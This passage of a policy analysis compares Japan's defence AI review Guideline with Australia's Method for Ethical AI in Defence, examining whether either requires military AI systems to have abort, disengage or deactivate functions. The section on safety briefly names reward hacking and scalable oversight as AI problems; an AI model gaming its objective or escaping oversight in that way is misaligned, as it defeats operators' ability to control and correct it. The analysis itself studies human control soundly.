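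PyOD finds unusual combinations in data with many variables. A developer could train it on an uncrewed boat's speed, heading, engine temperature and sensor readings from normal trips. During a later trip, it would score each new set of readings by how unusual it is. PyOD only produces the score, so the developer has to choose a threshold and write the code that responds when a score exceeds it. That code might sound an alarm, log the event or cut the engine. PyOD can also miss dangerous errors, because an AI model may misclassify a fishing boat as a warship with high confidence on a clear day when every reading looks ordinary.

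Another of the fourteen tools, for B-2 and B-5, detects inputs unlike the training data. The ministry says it helps with detecting unintended outcomes. The American "governable" principle pairs that ability with the ability to disengage and deactivate a system, and none of the tools does either. The ministry also suggests no tool for B-1, the item on operator control, so a team that used the appendix as its checklist could work through all fourteen tools without considering how to stop its machine. This gap might only reflect what the American collection contained, since testing an abort command requires a prototype and a test range more than a software library.

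In the appendix, the ministry recommends looking at databases of past AI incidents and consulting experts who know how earlier projects failed. This might still lead a team to consider how to stop its own system, because accounts of accidents tend to include what people did to stop the machine and why it didn't work.

Two less obvious questions could support a stop function, but only if the equipment already has one or a separate rule requires one. Under B-5, on reliability, reviewers ask whether the team can add AI without making the connected equipment less reliable. For example, if a conventional boat has an engine cut-off, the AI that now steers the boat should not interfere with it. Under B-7, reviewers ask about measures to keep the equipment in compliance with the law and the ministry's internal regulations. If a regulation requires a means of stopping some class of weapon, the review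 under B-7 would cover that requirement.

### The ministry's only words on stopping

The Guideline mentions stopping a machine once, in the background table that reproduces the ten measures of the Political Declaration. In the Japanese version of measure J, Japan's Ministry of Defense translates "disengaging" as stopping a deployed system's engagement (*kosen o teishi saseru*, 交戦を停止させる) and "deactivating" as stopping its operation (*sado o teishi saseru*, 作動を停止させる).

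*Kosen* means combat between opposing forces. The English "disengage" is broader, since a pilot can also disengage an autopilot. The Japanese wording has only the military sense, which makes the text clearer for an armed drone. A transport ship or a planning program does not take part in combat, so the first act has no meaning for them and only the second applies.

The two versions also describe the duty of endorsing states differently. In the English, they are "required to implement" the measures. The Japanese *motomerarete iru* (求められている) can also mean that they are called on to do so, which better suits a declaration without legal force.

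Several of the technical requirements closely resemble the declaration's measures. B-3 on bias resembles measure D, B-4 on transparency resembles measure F, and B-6 shares measure J's aim of reducing the risk of failure. Measure J also gives examples of safeguards, including the two ways of stopping a system. B-6 omits these examples, although they appear a few pages earlier in the ministry's own document. The ministry may have left them out because the same question has to apply to aircraft, boats and software. That would be reasonable, though measure J covers an even wider range of systems and still includes them.

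The ministry compares Requirement B with other countries' military AI principles in a chart, and takes the comparison as a sign that its requirements agree with international trends. Judging by the wording, B-6 is the closest Japanese counterpart to the American principle "governable", because both deal with systems that go wrong. B-1 is the next closest, because it deals with control. But neither item requires Japanese reviewers to ask about disengaging or deactivating a system.

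### Officials who review officials

Like Jiji Press, The Japan Times sees a challenge to objectivity because ministry officials screen the ministry's own research. The Japanese edition of the ministry's slides, *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025), labels the reviewers and project managers in both reviews as government (官). Only the outside experts who give opinions to the technical reviewers are labelled as private-sector (民).

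Those experts are the ministry's answer to the criticism, and they could help. A university engineer with no stake in the project may ask how to stop the boat when a colleague of the project manager would not. But the technical reviewers consult outsiders only when they consider it necessary, and the outsiders do not make the decision. The slides show no outside experts in the legal and policy review, where the ministry decides whether to cancel a project. Internal reviewers do have the advantage of being able to see secret plans and knowing how units operate in practice.

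Vague questions make the problem of objectivity worse. Two panels can look at the same drone and disagree about whether the operator's control is "appropriate", and an outsider reading the record later will have trouble telling which was right. But anybody at the test range can check whether the drone turns away within five seconds of an order.

The reviews also depend on how much data companies disclose about their AI, which is the other problem both outlets raised. Reviewers who cannot examine a model's training data will find it hard to predict when the model will fail. They can still test the stop function by ordering the machine to stop and watching what it does. But a few successful trials would not prove that the function works during every fault, because the AI might share a computer with the part that receives the order, and reviewers would need the company's design documents to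 check.

In the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), the minister said the Guideline has two objectives, risk management and predictability for businesses. The Guideline provides little predictability about stopping. A company designing an attack drone cannot tell from B-1 or B-6 whether the panel will require an abort command. A cautious company would include one and mention it under both items, but a company that wants to save weight or money can use the same text to justify leaving it out.

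The ministry may also have few reviewers. In March 2026, Hinata-Yamaguchi described its AI offices and units as small and many of their projects as early-stage. He partly blamed a cautious bureaucracy that resists changes in procedure. Early-stage projects would also help explain why no review results have become public.

### Beyond research and development

The Guideline's procedure ends when research and development ends. The ministry recommends involving future operators as early as possible, lending prototypes to units for trials and using what the units learn to improve the prototypes. These trials are a good time to find out whether a stop button is hard to reach with gloves on, or whether a crew notices a fault too late to press it. Once the project has checked the risks well enough for the units to manage them, the units take over that responsibility. After the handover, the Guideline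 no longer requires anyone to repeat the questions, even if a new model changes how the system behaves.

The Japanese appendix quotes a version of question B-5 on whether the team has examined the effects of retraining during operation. The version in the review table omits retraining, and the English appendix quotes that version. The Japanese wording looks like a remnant of an earlier draft, which suggests that Japan's Ministry of Defense once considered asking about retraining. Retraining matters for stopping because a stop function that relies on the AI to detect its own errors may behave differently after an update.

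Equipment that Japan's Ministry of Defense buys can bypass the procedure entirely. In slides from March 2026, the ministry describes trials, research and purchases of uncrewed equipment for gathering information, targeting, attack and combat support. Its draft budget for fiscal 2026 included 100.1 billion yen to introduce such equipment, and the ministry planned to complete a layered coastal defence called SHIELD during fiscal 2027. The slides do not make clear how much of this equipment uses machine learning. If the ministry buys a finished attack drone that uses machine learning, its promise not to introduce unlawful equipment still applies, but nobody has to ask the manufacturer the questions in B-1 or B-6.

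By late November 2026 the ministry did not appear to have issued a second version of the Guideline, though the higher-level policy had already changed. The Defence AI Vision requires both research and development and operational deployment to comply with humanitarian and domestic law, according to the Kyodo report in The Straits Times. Before the Vision's release, Defence Minister Koizumi promised that the ministry would not hesitate to make necessary revisions in such a fast-moving field, Jiji Press reported. VOV's *Nhật Bản công bố "Tầm nhìn AI Quốc phòng"*, a Vietnamese report on his 27 November press conference, adds that the ministry will quickly draw up a plan to turn the Vision into projects. That plan could extend the technical questions to purchases and systems in service, or the ministry could leave those questions to the units that operate the systems.

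## Australia's method for ethical AI in Defence

The Australian Method began with people submitting claims about military AI to a website and voting on them, whereas Japan's Ministry of Defense built its Guideline on positions it had already taken in treaty talks. People at the workshop had noticed that existing sets of ethical principles differed and sometimes contradicted each other, so the Method did not add another set.

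### How the workshop produced the Method

Kate Devitt, a philosopher at the Defence Science and Technology Group, and Wing Commander Michael Gan of the Royal Australian Air Force led the planning. The people who met in Canberra in 2019 included military officers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. Their organisations ranged from the International Committee of the Red Cross to weapons makers such as BAE Systems and Thales.

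The participants discussed eight uses of AI, one at each table, from applying force (which covers autonomous weapons) to managing personnel. The organisers asked for "hypotheses", simple claims that a reasonable person could accept or reject. Participants entered them on a website called BetterBeliefs, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. Devitt and colleagues report that 56 of the 104 people at the workshop used the site, adding 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence and casting 964 votes.

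A hypothesis counted only if more than 80% of voters agreed with it, more than 11 people contributed, and it had at least three pieces of evidence and an evidence score above 7. The score rose with the amount and quality of supporting evidence and fell when people added evidence against the claim. The organisers then consulted defence officials, compared the surviving hypotheses with existing frameworks, and sorted the results into 20 topics under five headings, which they call facets.

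If the Method's topics do not cover stopping, that does not mean the participants rejected the idea, because the Method omits every hypothesis that failed a test. Somebody may have proposed that every armed drone needs an abort command, and the proposal would have been left out if only ten people had responded to it. The Method calls the data patchy, and a summary of it by Devitt and colleagues recommends more workshops with more stakeholders.

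| Facet | Question, in paraphrase | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command; education |
| Governance | How do people control it? | Human factors; scope; confidence; resilience; transparency; effectiveness; integration |
| Trust | What makes it trustworthy? | Safety; authority pathway; test and evaluation; misuse and risks; supply chain; sovereign capability (not depending on foreign suppliers); data subjects |
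| Law | How does its use stay within the law? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability; explainability |

A rule on stopping would most obviously belong under governance. Devitt and colleagues write that the point at which humans exercise control will vary with the system and its surroundings, and they quote General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, to the same effect. The point of control could be an abort command in flight for one weapon and the commander's decision to launch for another.

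### The checklist

A project would normally start with the checklist. *Case Study* by Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), which the Defence Science and Technology Group published as the first formal application of the Method, describes all three tools as being for AI project managers and their teams. In the checklist, the team has six things to do:

1. Describe the military context in which people will use the AI.
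2. Explain what types of decision the AI supports.
3. Explain how the AI works with human operators, so that decisions are effective and ethical, and what countermeasures protect against misuse.
4. Explain which frameworks the project will use.
5. Employ experts to guide development.
6. Use suitable tests to reduce risk.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* recommends that teams assess ethics from design to deployment, but it sets no date for completing the checklist. A team that starts early can still change the machine cheaply.

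The third item comes closest to addressing how to stop a system. An engineer explaining how an operator works with an armed drone might well describe how the operator calls it back. But the engineer could also answer fully by describing only a clear map display and a confirmation screen before launch. The countermeasures in the same item concern misuse, so they do not cover a drone that malfunctions while a careful operator is using it.

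Two other items could lead a team to consider how to stop a system, through material in the annexes. The second item refers teams to a list of decision types, which includes whether to continue with a mission or consider alternatives when conditions change. A team that gives this decision to a human has to work out how that person would make the machine carry it out. The fourth item refers teams to a table of existing frameworks for examples, including the American "governable" principle, which covers the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. An Australian project that chose the American principles as its framework would therefore commit to a stop function, but another project could choose a different framework from the table and make no such commitment.

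The checklist has no scores or pass mark. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* states no consequence for a bad answer and does not name anyone outside the project who must read the checklist.

### The ethical risk matrix

In the second tool, the team lists its activities and the ethical issue each one addresses. It then estimates the risk, sets out actions, a timeline and the intended outcome, names a responsible person and records progress. In the worked example, which is about bias in an algorithm, the risk is "high", the action is to evaluate the bias and remove it during the first two quarters, and the work is half finished.

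The matrix would work well for a stop function, because someone would have to build the function by a certain date, but it would work equally well for a project without one. In the invented example below, two teams have each built an attack drone and filled in every column properly.

| Column | Team that adds an abort command | Team that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Designing the operator's controls | Designing the operator's controls |
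| Ethical issue | The operator may see a civilian after launch | The operator may launch at the wrong target |
| Risk | High | High |
| Actions | Add an abort command and test it against jamming | Train operators to check each target twice |
| Timeline | First two quarters | First two quarters |
| Outcome | The drone turns away when ordered | Fewer mistaken launches |
| Responsible person | Lead engineer | Training officer |
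| Status | Half complete | Complete |

The second team treated a real risk, and its training may save lives, but its operators still can't do anything if a child walks into view after launch. The matrix has no column for the risk that remains after treatment, where this problem would show up, and no space for a senior officer to accept or reject that risk.

The risk column has a different weakness. Teams are to estimate the risk "to the project objectives" if they leave an issue alone. In the worked example, the benefit of removing bias is a lower risk to the project, for instance through more support from stakeholders. A danger to civilians is often a danger to the project too, since a drone strike on a school may well end the programme. However, a heavier radio for abort orders would protect people near the target, while its weight might prevent the drone from reaching the range in the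 contract. A manager who took the column literally could record the radio as the risk.

The Method aims to make people accountable by assigning somebody to each risk. This works for risks that appear in the matrix. If nobody thinks of stopping the AI, the matrix has no row for it, and nobody is accountable for the omission.

### The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan

For the largest projects, the contractor writes a plan, known as the LEAPP, describing how it will ensure that AI software meets the Commonwealth's legal and ethical requirements. A project needs a LEAPP if its ethical risk assessment is above "a certain threshold". The method does not define this threshold, and the matrix has no scale to compare with it.

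The Method contains a draft of the instructions a contractor would receive. The contractor would have to describe, among other things:

- the conditions in which the software must work and the decisions it will make or support
- how it works with human operators
- countermeasures within the software against misuse
- the ethical frameworks and experts behind it
- the tests and the design milestones at which they take place
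- how the project divides functions between people, hardware and software
- the methods used to answer the five facet questions, including "How is AI controlled?"

The draft only requires the contractor to describe things in a plan, although its repeated use of "shall" makes it sound like a design standard. If the contractor explains that commanders control a drone by choosing its area and time limit before launch, the plan is complete, even if nobody can recall the drone.

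The division of functions is promising because a contractor who has to list every function and assign it to a person or a machine will have trouble avoiding the question of who breaks off an attack. The milestones help too, because a test can reveal a missing abort command before the design is final.

The draft has no criteria for accepting or rejecting a plan, so the consequences of a bad answer would depend on the contract. Defence would use the plan to see what the contractor intends, assess progress and risk, and prepare its own work, including legal reviews of weapons. The contractor must also supply a table showing where the plan deals with each instruction. The table would make an omitted heading easy to spot, but an official would need some other basis for objecting to the substance of an answer.

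The draft leaves room for such a basis. The only applicable document it lists is the "XXXX Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", with "XXXX" in place of a reference number. If Defence wrote that framework and included a rule on stopping, every contractor with a LEAPP would have to take account of it. Devitt and colleagues mark the draft as an example without official approval, and they planned to circulate it for comment before Defence considered using it in contracts.

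None of the three tools contains a design requirement for a stop function. The third checklist item and the question of how AI is controlled create general duties that may imply one. They are not review criteria either, because nobody outside the project has to judge the answers. The LEAPP would come closer to providing review criteria if Defence adopted it and gave an official the power to reject a plan.

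### Where the words for stopping appear

The words for stopping appear in only three places in the full report and its annexes:

| Term | Place | Context | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Protected symbols and surrender | Software that keeps an anti-aircraft missile from hitting a passenger aircraft | Example of a proposed technology |
| Abort | De-escalation | An American strike on Iran that the president called off in 2019 | Example from the news |
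| Disengage, deactivate | Annex comparing ethical frameworks | The American "governable" principle | Quotation from another framework |
| Halt, override, terminate, shut down, fail-safe, off-switch | None | None | Absent |

None of these is a question for a project to answer or a function that a system must have.

Devitt and colleagues quote the American principle as an advisory board recommended it in 2019, which differs slightly from the version the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The 2019 wording provides "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing unintended behaviour, making explicit that a machine might stop itself. It also specifically mentions "escalatory" behaviour, so it would clearly cover a patrol drone that starts firing warning shots without orders.

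*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* includes a clear model for a rule on stopping, the American one, and lists it in the governance row beside the paper's own topics. The paper presents the frameworks for information only, without recommending one. That explains why it does not adopt the American rule, but not why it does not turn the rule into a question, as it does with so much else.

### Operators who have to know when to step in

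The Method warns of a "loss of control" only once in its own text, in the discussion of human factors. It raises the concern that autonomous technology will disrupt military structures, decision-making and the relationship between people and machines. If armed forces do not think about these problems carefully, the result could be an unacceptable loss of control. The warning is about institutions as much as machines. A headquarters that approves whatever its software suggests has lost control in this sense, even if it can switch the software off. As remedies, the Method discusses research into how people use machines and better design of the partnership between them.

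Under scope, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* expresses scepticism about full autonomy because it needs very high reliability, which nobody had yet achieved. It lists brittleness and "graceful degradation" among the unsolved problems. Graceful degradation means that a damaged system loses its abilities gradually rather than all at once. This helps a drone get home with a broken sensor, but it also means a weapon may go on attacking with poorer information when it would be safer to stop.

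The topic of confidence deals with a practical difficulty for anybody with a stop button, namely how to tell that the machine is wrong. Participants considered whether AI that gives advice should also report how sure it is. Devitt and colleagues point out that the usual figure is not enough. Many image classifiers give each possible label a score and convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

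share of label *i* = e^(score of *i*) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

Suppose a model has only two labels, truck and tank, and scores an object 4 for truck and 1 for tank. The formula converts these scores to about 95% for truck and 5% for tank. The percentages always add up to 100%, so the model cannot output "neither", even if the object is a school bus. The operator sees "truck, 95%" and lets the attack continue.

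The Method therefore calls for a second kind of confidence, about whether the model has learned to recognise this kind of object at all. It says that developers have to obtain this by other means, and that conveying several kinds of uncertainty to a person without overloading her is an unsolved problem. It also says that people need to understand when to trust the AI and when to intervene. That is the best argument in the Method for considering the operator and the stop function together, though the Method does not discuss how she would intervene.

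### Safety and resilience

On safety, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* borrows a list of problems from civilian AI research. A safe system avoids harmful side effects while it pursues its goal. It does not engage in "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It explores new behaviour safely and stays safe in conditions unlike its training. It also has "scalable oversight", so people can check its actions even when there are too many to watch one by one.

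Oversight of this kind means checking. An officer who reviews a random tenth of a drone swarm's decisions each evening has oversight, even though she cannot interrupt any of them. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* also acknowledges that tests offer limited guarantees for systems that adapt in unforeseen conditions. An engineer would usually take this as a reason to add an emergency stop, to protect against faults that testing missed. The paper concludes only that people need to understand the levels of risk when they design and deploy such systems.

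An emergency stop fits better under resilience. A resilient system can foresee, contain and recover from abnormal situations, and an emergency stop contains a problem by preventing it from getting worse. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* discusses using AI to detect anomalies and then reasoning about how and when to reconfigure the system. Switching off a faulty part would be one way to reconfigure it.

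A team can give a good answer on resilience by making a weapon harder to stop. For example, a drone that completes its attack despite jamming is resilient against the enemy, but its own commander also cannot call off the attack if he changes his mind.

### Checks before firing and weapons that turn away

An "authority pathway" is a tool that makes sure an operator has completed certain steps before acting. Devitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter. Several pieces of evidence pointed to a civilian flight, including the civilian identification signal recorded by the ship's computers. Another American ship also tracked the aircraft climbing when the *Vincennes* crew reported a descent. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could have shown the commander such evidence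 and how likely it was that the aircraft was civilian.

This might have saved everyone on board by preventing the launch. An authority pathway can prevent a bad attack from starting, but it doesn't help when an attack seems right at launch and turns out to be wrong a minute later. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* also notes that a commander under pressure may not have time to evaluate several scenarios.

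The Method describes a stop function most clearly under the topic of protected symbols. In 2018, Jason Scholz (a co-author of the Method) and Jai Galliott had proposed "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which would only keep weapons from doing things that are plainly forbidden, rather than try to make ethical choices in general. A weapon with MinAI could recognise a red cross and divert its own strike. An anti-aircraft missile could avoid hitting an airliner, and the Method cites the loss of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 as a case where MinAI might have helped.

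MinAI is a stop function in the full sense, because a weapon that diverts its own strike has disengaged itself. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* strongly supports it, stating that no missile should be permitted to hit an airliner full of civilians. But the paper presents MinAI only as an example within a topic, and none of the tools includes a question about it.

Its coverage is also narrow. The machine responds only to symbols or shapes it has learned, so it would not help an operator who spots a child beside a legitimate target. The paper warns that fighters already misuse the red cross, for example by packing ambulances with explosives, and that an enemy might paint a protected symbol on a military vehicle to fool the AI. Doing so is perfidy, a breach of the law of war, but the missile would still have turned away from a legitimate target. Designers would have to decide whether a commander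 could overrule the AI's refusal, which would make the protection depend on the commander's judgement again.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* also gives an example, under de-escalation, that is less directly about stopping military AI. In June 2019 President Trump called off an attack on Iran about ten minutes before it was due to begin, explaining that some 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed American drone. The paper uses the story to show how uncrewed machines may change decisions about escalation, and does not discuss what the president's order would have required of an autonomous weapon. It is still a real case of someone calling off an attack that was going to plan.

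### One operator and seventeen vehicles

Gaetjens and colleagues applied the Method to an imagined command system in which one person directs many uncrewed vehicles. They modelled it on Allied IMPACT, a research system from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles, a job that would ordinarily have taken about 68 people. The operator calls a "play", such as "search an area", and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. The imagined system would also monitor the operator's voice and eyes for signs of overload, and could take over some of her tasks when she is struggling.

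One person did the work for the study in about eight weeks. The team used the 20 topics and a modified version of the checklist but did not fill in the risk matrix or write a LEAPP, so no risk has a named owner or a deadline.

The team did identify several ways in which people could lose control:

| Problem | Treatment in the study |
|---|---|
| Operators and commanders might not be able to override the system in every case. | The team recommends a Defence-wide framework for accountability. |
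| An operator might not be able to take full manual control when parts of the system stop working together. | It calls for rigorous testing, quick repair, and thought about training. |
| A cyber-attack might take the AI offline and leave the operator with more work than she can handle. | It calls for backup arrangements and offers a training scenario. |
| People might not know how to override the AI, or what happens if they do. | It recommends education and training. |
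| An operator might want to switch off the monitoring of her own mental workload. | It leaves this as an open question. |

The treatments are mostly about people and policy. The team is rightly concerned that operators may be blamed for machines they could barely influence. An accountability framework can settle who is responsible for a bad outcome, but it does not give operators more influence. In the topic-by-topic analysis, the team neither lists the inability to call off an attack as a separate risk nor recommends an abort command.

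An "override" can mean stopping a machine or letting it do something its software would have prevented. The team considers the second kind in one part of the study, where it asks whether an operator should be able to overrule a policy built into the software. In its example, an operator deliberately breaks an airspace rule to achieve an outcome. The team sees the danger and asks how to balance flexibility against abuse. A project that promised only "a human override" would leave it unclear which kind it meant.

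If a vehicle in Allied IMPACT loses contact with the command system, it can complete its mission and return to a set position. Gaetjens and colleagues present this as the system's main resilience feature. They are surely right for a vehicle that is taking photographs, but if the vehicle is carrying a weapon, nobody can call it back once the link has gone. The team was considering how the system survives attack, and persistence is a strength in that context. Its safety analysis might have caught the problem, but the team focused that analysis on biased algorithms because it saw bias as the main way in which AI differs from other complex systems. It also made clear that a full safety analysis was beyond the scope of the study.

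Some faults from the 2018 exercise would have undermined a stop function even if the designers had provided one. The tool that guides an operator through the steps for firing a weapon failed to update during an engagement. When several engagements were under way, operators could not always tell which one the tool was showing. The system did not alert operators to incoming chat messages or let them acknowledge one. An operator might therefore abort the wrong attack or miss a commander's order to cease fire. Such faults are unsurprising because Allied IMPACT was a demonstration system that nobody meant to deploy, but they show that a stop command depends on the screen, the messages and the operator's attention as well as on the vehicle.

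### Athena AI

The Method has also been applied to Athena AI, software that helps troops recognise people and objects they must not attack. Its Australian developer, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering, took part in the Canberra workshop. Athena AI advises people and, unlike the vehicles, does not steer anything. It carries out no attacks itself, so stopping it means deactivating it rather than breaking off an attack.

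If the software starts marking hospitals as ordinary buildings, the unit should switch it off. But if it makes an occasional mistake and otherwise catches hospitals that tired soldiers would miss, switching it off may put more patients in danger. The unit also needs to know whether its people can still identify hospitals by eye. Such a product could easily meet a rule that every system must have an off-switch, but the unit would still have to decide when to use it.

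### Whether a voluntary method is enough

The tactical command study provides most of the published assessment of the Method on these points. It is not independent, because Devitt co-wrote both reports and the same organisation published them. Gaetjens and colleagues found the Method comprehensive and especially valued its flexibility. Working through the individual topics revealed risks that the team would otherwise have missed.

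The team also criticised the Method for having too many topics for a small team, leaving several terms undefined and connecting the topics only loosely to the tools. They suggested writing three or four questions for each topic and using them to complete the checklist. They also suggested rating each topic from 1 to 3 for a given system, where 3 means a significant risk that the project must address before deployment. Together these changes would make the Method much stronger on stopping, because a question about how an operator halts the system could go under resilience, and a rating of 3 would prevent the project from moving on without an answer. The team proposed adding several topics, including security, interfaces and the ability to contest a decision, but did not propose adding stopping.

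The flexibility that the team praised is also the method's main weakness. The team advises users to feel comfortable choosing the parts most relevant to their system. Users whose system has no abort command, and who do not want to pay for one, can choose other parts. They can then fill in their register honestly and in detail, and it will look like careful ethical work to any reader who does not already know what is missing.

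Defenders of the Method can reply that a short, fixed list of rules would also miss things. A rule that every weapon must accept an abort order would do little for automatic defences that fire within a second, and it would not cover an uncrewed supply truck, which is not a weapon. A team that starts from the context would see that a truck on a public road needs an emergency brake. It might also see that an attack drone needs more than an abort button, such as a radio that works in the hills where it will fly and a safe response when the link fails.

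This is a good reason to consider context, but a weaker reason to leave out stopping. The checklist could have included one more question alongside the existing ones: how does somebody stop this system, and if nobody can, why is that acceptable? A missile-defence team could answer in a paragraph, but a team building a slow attack drone would find it much harder to justify having no abort command.

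The reply also assumes that somebody will insist on the right answer. An expert who studies the context may conclude that the drone must have an abort command, and the Method lets her record this as an action. If the project manager deletes the row, she has no procedure for objecting. The project has to act on her conclusion only if a contract, a military order or the law requires it.

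## Australian legal reviews and policy outside the method

An Australian team that ignores the Method must still obey the law of war and the Department of Defence's policies. For a new weapon, the first legal duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law.

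### What an Article 36 review examines

The reviewers compare evidence about the weapon with the law. Sanders (2024), a former legal officer in the Australian Army, writes in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* that they rely on test data and information from the developers. For a bullet, the main evidence might be how often it hits its target at a given distance. The reviewers have more to judge for an autonomous weapon. Her examples include whether the software correctly recognises the objects it may strike, and whether the weapon can determine when to abort a strike because something else has entered the area its warhead would damage.

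In that example the machine stops itself, without an order from an operator. Sanders gives it as an illustration and cites no Defence rule, but it shows that an Australian legal review could depend on a stop function. Sanders treats how reliably the weapon must abort as a policy decision about acceptable legal risk.

Devitt and Copeland (2022) write in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that a thorough review must also ensure that operators understand an autonomous weapon's functions, its limits and the likely consequences of using it. They must be reasonably confident about how it will operate before they deploy it. This knowledge doesn't help them change anything after launch.

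The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires personnel to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" when they study, develop, acquire or adopt AI in a weapon system. The advice determines whether the project needs a legal review and at which stages. The need for review can arise again at any point in the weapon's life, so a new version of a drone's targeting software could require another one. Japan's reviews, by contrast, end with research and development.

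Article 36 covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare, so an uncrewed supply truck falls outside it, and lawyers could argue over whether it covers a program that recommends targets. It also does not oblige states to publish their reviews, and outsiders cannot tell whether Australian reviewers have ever rejected a weapon for lacking a way to call it back.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

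The rules that reviewers must apply include Article 57 of the same protocol, on precautions in attack. Article 57(2)(b) requires those carrying out an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Suppose a drone can circle over a district for two hours before it attacks, and its operator cannot recall it. Forty minutes after launch, she learns that families have moved into the building it is about to strike. Article 57 requires her side to cancel the attack, but she has no way to do so. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that using the drone this way would lead to breaches of the article, and that the drone needs an abort command or software that reliably aborts by itself.

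Artillery shells are a weak comparison for such a drone. Nobody can recall a shell either, but it lands so soon after firing that little can become apparent in that time.

The duty to cancel also depends on what "becomes apparent", so it may never arise if the drone sends back no pictures and nobody watches the district. A state should not be able to avoid the duty by keeping its operators ignorant. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, and a reviewer could object to such a design on those grounds. But "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a commander might still defend using a drone that cannot be recalled where jamming would block any order to abort.

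When a legal review raises doubts about a weapon, the most likely result is a restriction on how it may be used. Reviewers might approve the drone only for open sea, or for five-minute flights, without requiring changes to its design. Australia's stated policy allows this. In *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), the government promised not to deploy a capability "if it cannot be used in accordance with Australia's international law obligations". An unrecallable drone can be used lawfully over empty ocean, so the promise, read literally, does not exclude it. Commanders have to keep it away from places where its use would be unlawful.

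An Article 36 review is therefore a review criterion, and for weapons it is a binding one.

### The system of control

In 2019 Australia gave the UN talks on autonomous weapons a broader account of how its forces control weapons, in a working paper titled *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*). In this account, people control a weapon through many decisions over its life, from the government's choice to acquire it to the inquiry after its use. Sanders uses the example of a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier fires it, other people have decided to buy that model, tested it, checked that it is lawful, trained him and given him rules on when to shoot.

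Devitt and Copeland list the paper's nine stages. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of a decision about stopping that would fit each stage.

| Stage | A decision about stopping that would fit |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Defence requires an abort command on every weapon that flies for more than five minutes. |
| 2. Design and development | Engineers choose a radio and decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. |
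| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Testers order the weapon to break off and time its response. |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Operators practise aborting an attack. |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | A commander chooses a recallable weapon for a crowded area. |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | Planners limit the flight to ten minutes. |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | The crew rehearses under jamming. |
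| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Orders state who may call off an attack. |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Investigators ask why nobody aborted a mistaken strike. |

None of the stage titles mentions aborting, overriding or ending an operation. Neither Sanders' summary of the paper nor Devitt and Copeland's includes a rule that a weapon must accept an order to stop. Sanders instead reads the approach as meaning that, with suitable design choices and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes "without human intervention past the decision to deploy the system".

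The 2019 paper mostly describes existing practice. Sanders calls the approach a reframing of the way the military already acquires and deploys weapons, and writes that Australia still has to supply the standards. Australia considered a ban on autonomous weapons premature, and in November 2018 it asked for talks based more on how modern militaries exercise human control, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. Australia added that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems "have no military utility". A 2020 concept document from the Australian Defence Force, which Devitt and Copeland quote, describes the 2019 paper as part of an attempt to show that existing humanitarian law is enough, so the paper was unlikely to propose new rules.

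Others at the talks wanted firmer wording. In another working paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a system are "absolute minimum requirements" for countering one of the risks of autonomous weapons. According to the paper, designers must also make it possible for a human to intervene in time, though even that is "no panacea".

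### Self-deactivation in the 2023 draft articles

Four years later Australia helped to write the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) with Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The draft articles are closer to a set of rules. They would allow states to develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control the effects of the weapons' attacks, as the law requires in the circumstances. Measures to ensure this should include testing, legal reviews and considering features that reduce the risk to civilians. Some of these features limit how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates, for example through "self-destruct, self-deactivation, or self-neutralization mechanisms".

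A designer has to consider such features but may reject them. Self-deactivation is an example within an example, much like the acts in measure J of the Political Declaration. It also serves a narrower purpose than a control that lets an operator stop the system. A timer that switches a drone off after an hour would be self-deactivation, but it would not help an operator who needs to stop the drone after ten minutes.

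The article on precautions in attack suggests monitoring the weapon's operation. None of the seven articles repeats the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. That duty would still apply, because the six states say the draft does not create legal obligations or authorise departures from existing ones.

Austria's working paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2023), dated ten days earlier, included the missing ability. It would require those who authorise the use of a weapon to be able to "readjust, interrupt or deactivate" it if it would otherwise operate outside the context for which they made their legal judgements. A state that followed this rule would need a working stop function on any weapon that could drift outside that context. Australia and Japan put their names to the other text, which leaves the choice to designers.

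### The 2026 policy settings

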